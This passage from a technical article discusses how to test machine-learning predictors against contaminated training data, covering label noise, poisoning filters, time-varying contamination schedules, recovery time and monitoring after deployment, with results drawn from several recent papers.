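| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |

The sequence autoencoder had the best clean score of all eleven detectors, but 1% contamination with randomly chosen attack records cut its score to 0.440, almost as low as it ever went. A sweep that started at 5% would have shown the damage but not how little contamination causes it.

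The isolation forest lost nothing, yet principal component analysis did better even in its worst condition. Any summary that measures a loss from a starting point favours predictors that start low. The same problem affects the "forgetting" score in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks. Forgetting is a model's accuracy on a task just after learning it, minus its accuracy on that task at the end. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback*, trained a language model with random wrong labels at four levels:

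| Wrong labels | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.7% | 1.7 points |
| 30% | 81.2% | 4.2 points |
| 40% | 78.7% | 3.7 points |
| 50% | 74.0% | −2.2 points |

At 50%, the model's measured forgetting is negative. Yang and colleagues explain that it had learned each task so badly that it had little to forget. *ErrorEraser* (2025) describes the same effect in image classifiers, where forgetting seemed to decrease as wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%. Reports of a fall in score should therefore also give the lowest score.

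### What a sweep leaves out

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate. If researchers choose them with clean data, or separately for each contamination level, the test measures how the method would do for a user who has clean data or knows the contamination level. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied methods that learn from the labels of several fallible crowdworkers. On one dataset, the method that did best with default settings fell to fifth when the team tuned every method on true labels, and the method in ninth place rose to first. They list 15 earlier comparisons and found none that systematically tuned its methods on noisy labels. But noisy labels are usually all a user has, because a clean validation set would require manual labelling, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes.

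Deciding when to stop training causes a similar problem, because networks learn real patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. Most studies report either the best test accuracy at any point in training or the average over the last few passes through the data. A user can't find the best point without a clean test set. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore also reports the test accuracy at the point where accuracy on noisy validation data is highest, a point that a user could find in practice.

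Tuning on one kind of contamination may not help with another. Ozbek and colleagues chose the final settings of their autoencoders partly by how well each performed when the training data included 10% of attack records that resembled normal operation. The sequence autoencoder still lost half its score when the training data included 1% of randomly chosen attack records.

Most sweeps over contamination levels use random errors, although real errors are often systematic and do more harm. The resulting curve shows the predictor's performance only on the kind of bad data that the tester added.

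Sweeps also hold the contamination level constant. Nagaraj and colleagues tested whether this matters by mislabeling an average of 30% of activity data from motion sensors, either at a constant rate or on one of five changing schedules. A standard correction method that assumes a constant rate scored 88.3% when the rate was constant and between 81.3% and 86.5% on the changing schedules. Their method, which estimates how the rate changes, scored 97.9% with a constant rate and between 94.9% and 98.3% on the changing schedules. Individual runs varied by several points, so the smaller differences may be chance. The rate changed with position within each recorded sequence, and every sequence followed the same schedule, which is simpler than a level that drifts from month to month.

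A test with constant contamination can also make a useful feature look worthless. *ANML* (2026), which presents a method for weighting training data, tests giving older data less weight. This didn't help on standard benchmarks, but it cut the error rate from 14.4% to 12.6% when older labels were more likely to be out of date and 30% of the data was adversarial. When labels went out of date faster, the bad data overwhelmed every version of the method.

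Finally, the "clean" test set may contain wrong labels. Random errors mainly make it harder to tell which predictor is better. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the test labels are wrong at random. Predictors with true accuracies of 95% and 90% will score 77% and 74% on average. The order is still right, but the gap is smaller and the scores are noisier, so detecting the gap takes more than seven times as many test cases. Herde and colleagues cite a proof that noisy labels remain a reliable guide when the chance of an error depends only on the true class and, within each class, the right label is the most common one.

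Systematic errors in the test labels can reverse the ranking of models. On RVL-CDIP, the dataset of scanned pages that Larson and Leach checked, a model that classified every test page correctly would score only about 88%, far below models that have learned to reproduce the labeling errors.

### A fuller protocol

A better test hides the contamination level from the method. The tester fixes one procedure for choosing settings, runs it unchanged at every level including zero, and gives it only noisy data to tune on. To interpret the result, the tester compares the method with one that uses a fixed guess at the level and with an oracle, which receives the true level.

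*TraceGuard* (2026) compares its filter, which removes poisoned examples from multimodal training data, with both. In one attack, 20% of the examples were poisoned. The filter removed 20.07% of the data, including every poisoned example, and the attack's success rate dropped from 99.2% to 4.0%. In another, half the data was poisoned, and the filter and the oracle each removed half. The filter caught 92.1% of the poisoned examples and the oracle 50.8%, about what removing a random half would achieve. Knowing the level helps little if a method can't tell which examples are bad. The paper also reports that the filter can miss small amounts of poison and underestimate large ones. Its measurements of the effect on trained models come from only one run per condition.

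The protocol should also vary the number of bad examples separately from their share, because planted backdoors depend mostly on the number. Four training sets are enough for a first check:

| Size of training set | 100 bad examples | 1,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The two sets with 1% will give similar results if the damage depends on the share of bad examples, and the two sets in each column will give similar results if it depends on the number. The tester should also state how the bad examples were introduced. Ozbek and colleagues set their contamination levels relative to the clean data, so adding 10% attack records made the final share 9.09%, while altering 10% of the existing records left it at 10%.

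To test how a predictor handles changes in contamination over time, the tester can replay schedules with the same total contamination but different timing. Suppose a firm retrains A and B every month on that month's data, and contamination averages 8% over the year.

| Schedule | Average of A | Average of B | Worst month of A | Worst month of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 8% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 95% | 88.8% |
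| Rising steadily from 2.5% to 13.5% | 83.3% | 88.8% | 60% | 86.6% |
| Ten clean months and two at 48% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 60% | 72.8% |

The constant schedule makes A look clearly better, the rising one favours B, and the burst gives nearly equal averages.

The tester should also measure recovery time, the delay between the last bad data and the return to normal accuracy. If the firm retrains each month on that month's data alone, both predictors recover as soon as the burst ends. If it uses the latest three months of data, contamination in the training window is 16%, 32%, 32% and 16% in successive months, then zero. A therefore spends four months at 60% instead of two, and neither predictor recovers until the third month after the burst.

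Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, ran a test of this kind in simulation. Their predictor learns the normal background power at a radio receiver and raises an alarm when an unauthorised transmitter appears. It keeps learning because the background drifts, and a gate based on a running average of about ten measurements is meant to keep suspicious measurements out of the training data. They spread 100 contaminated measurements over a window of 400, in bursts of different lengths.

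When the bad measurements came in one burst of 100, the gate let in 8.6% of them, and alarms covered 95.2% of the intrusion. When they were scattered singly through the window, the gate let in 99.6% and alarm coverage fell to 6.7%, because the running average smoothed each one out. Bursts were more dangerous for the retraining windows in the previous section, so a tester can't assume that one schedule is always the worst. Without the gate, burst length made little difference. Adding a second check on each individual measurement greatly reduced the harm from short bursts but didn't eliminate it.

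The simulation also shows why a tester needs several contamination schedules to compare two defences. While the gate is closed, the predictor can either freeze its estimate of the background or extend the recent trend. After an intrusion of 800 measurements, the frozen version took 306 measurements to recover and the trend-following version took 50. But when the intruder's signal rose slowly to 1.8 decibels over 1,200 measurements, neither gate detected it. The frozen version absorbed 1.73 decibels of the signal into its background estimate, and the trend-following version absorbed 1.84 and then overshot to 2.01.

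Theory also suggests reporting recovery time alongside the breakdown point. *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses how to learn a system's behaviour from measurements that an attacker corrupts at random times. Its first guarantee requires the chance of an attack at each step to be below 1/(2s), where s is the number of consecutive steps the analysis groups together. Under an extra condition, the limit rises to 50% (from 10% when s = 5), but the learner needs longer to recover because it depends on stretches with no attack. With s = 5 and an attack rate of 40%, only about 13% of the stretches that start clean are guaranteed to stay clean.

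Few tests published in 2025 and 2026 vary contamination over time, and no standard benchmark seems to do so across repeated retraining. *TimeLAVA* (2026) reports one of the few, for a method that finds bad stretches in time series. The test added wrong labels to three health datasets at random, periodically, or at a rate that grew or shrank over time, with average rates from 5% to 20%. With periodic errors averaging 15%, the method found the wrong labels with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.65 and 0.52 for two rival methods. With random errors, it was only about as good as the weaker rival. The test did not measure how accurate a predictor trained on the remaining data would be.

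### Monitoring after deployment

A firm already using a predictor can't run a sweep on live data, because it doesn't know the contamination level and has few clean labels, but it can still monitor incoming records. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running robust estimate of the data's centre and spread, and flags each new record that lies too far from the centre.

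The share of flagged records gives a rough lower bound on contamination. Suppose 5% of clean records exceed the cutoff and the method flags 12% of this month's records. If it catches every contaminated record, 0.07/0.95, or 7.4%, of the data is contaminated. If it misses some, more of the data is contaminated. The bound relies on the 5% rate still holding, but a real change in the data could raise that rate and so increase the flagged share. The method also doesn't flag records that look ordinary but have wrong labels, so the bound doesn't account for them.

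Checking labels is more direct but takes time. In the second section, the firm needed about 220 checked cases to catch B's seven-point drop in a bad month. With only 50 a month, each monthly score has a random error of about four points, so a single bad month could easily go unnoticed. Pooling four months cuts the error to two points, and a lasting seven-point drop would stand out. Pooling therefore suits a slow decline better than a burst. The checked cases must also be recent, and *TimeLAVA* warns that reference data need regular updates when the data change.

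Some methods need no labels. The firm can count how often A and B disagree, as in the second section, and researchers have used unlabelled samples to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. These methods only estimate how well a model is doing now. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict a lasting decline before it happened, using only measurements from training.

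Monin trained small image networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Every training image had a pixel whose colour revealed the class, and the clean test images had none. In many runs, accuracy on the training and test images rose together at first, then diverged once the network came to rely on the pixel. Monin defined lasting degradation as a gap between the two accuracies of more than five percentage points that held in at least 81 of the next 90 training steps.

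A simple logistic regression then predicted whether this would happen within the next 200 steps. Its inputs were the current value, average, variation and slope of nine measurements from the latest 100 steps, including training loss, gradient size, and the network's confidence and entropy (how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the answers). Half of the test cases came shortly before a degradation and half came earlier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Monin also applied the regression, without retraining it, to a network with a different design.

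| Inputs | Correct on new runs of the same network | Correct on a different network |
|---|---|---|
| All nine measurements | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
| Number of training steps so far | 50% | 50% |

The signal was modest, and much of it didn't transfer. Recent history was essential for avoiding false warnings. In runs of the original network that never degraded, using the full set of inputs led to a false warning 3% of the time, while using only the current values did so 75–82% of the time.

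This is a long way from a working alarm for contaminated data. Every training image contained the misleading pixel, so the experiment didn't vary the contamination level, and Monin makes no claim about larger models or other kinds of change. The experiment also left out runs that degraded too early to give 500 steps of history, which would be the hardest to warn about. In practice, degradation would occur in far fewer than half of all cases. If it were about to happen in one case in a hundred, and the alarm caught 70% of those but gave false warnings in 3% of the rest, about four warnings in five would be false.
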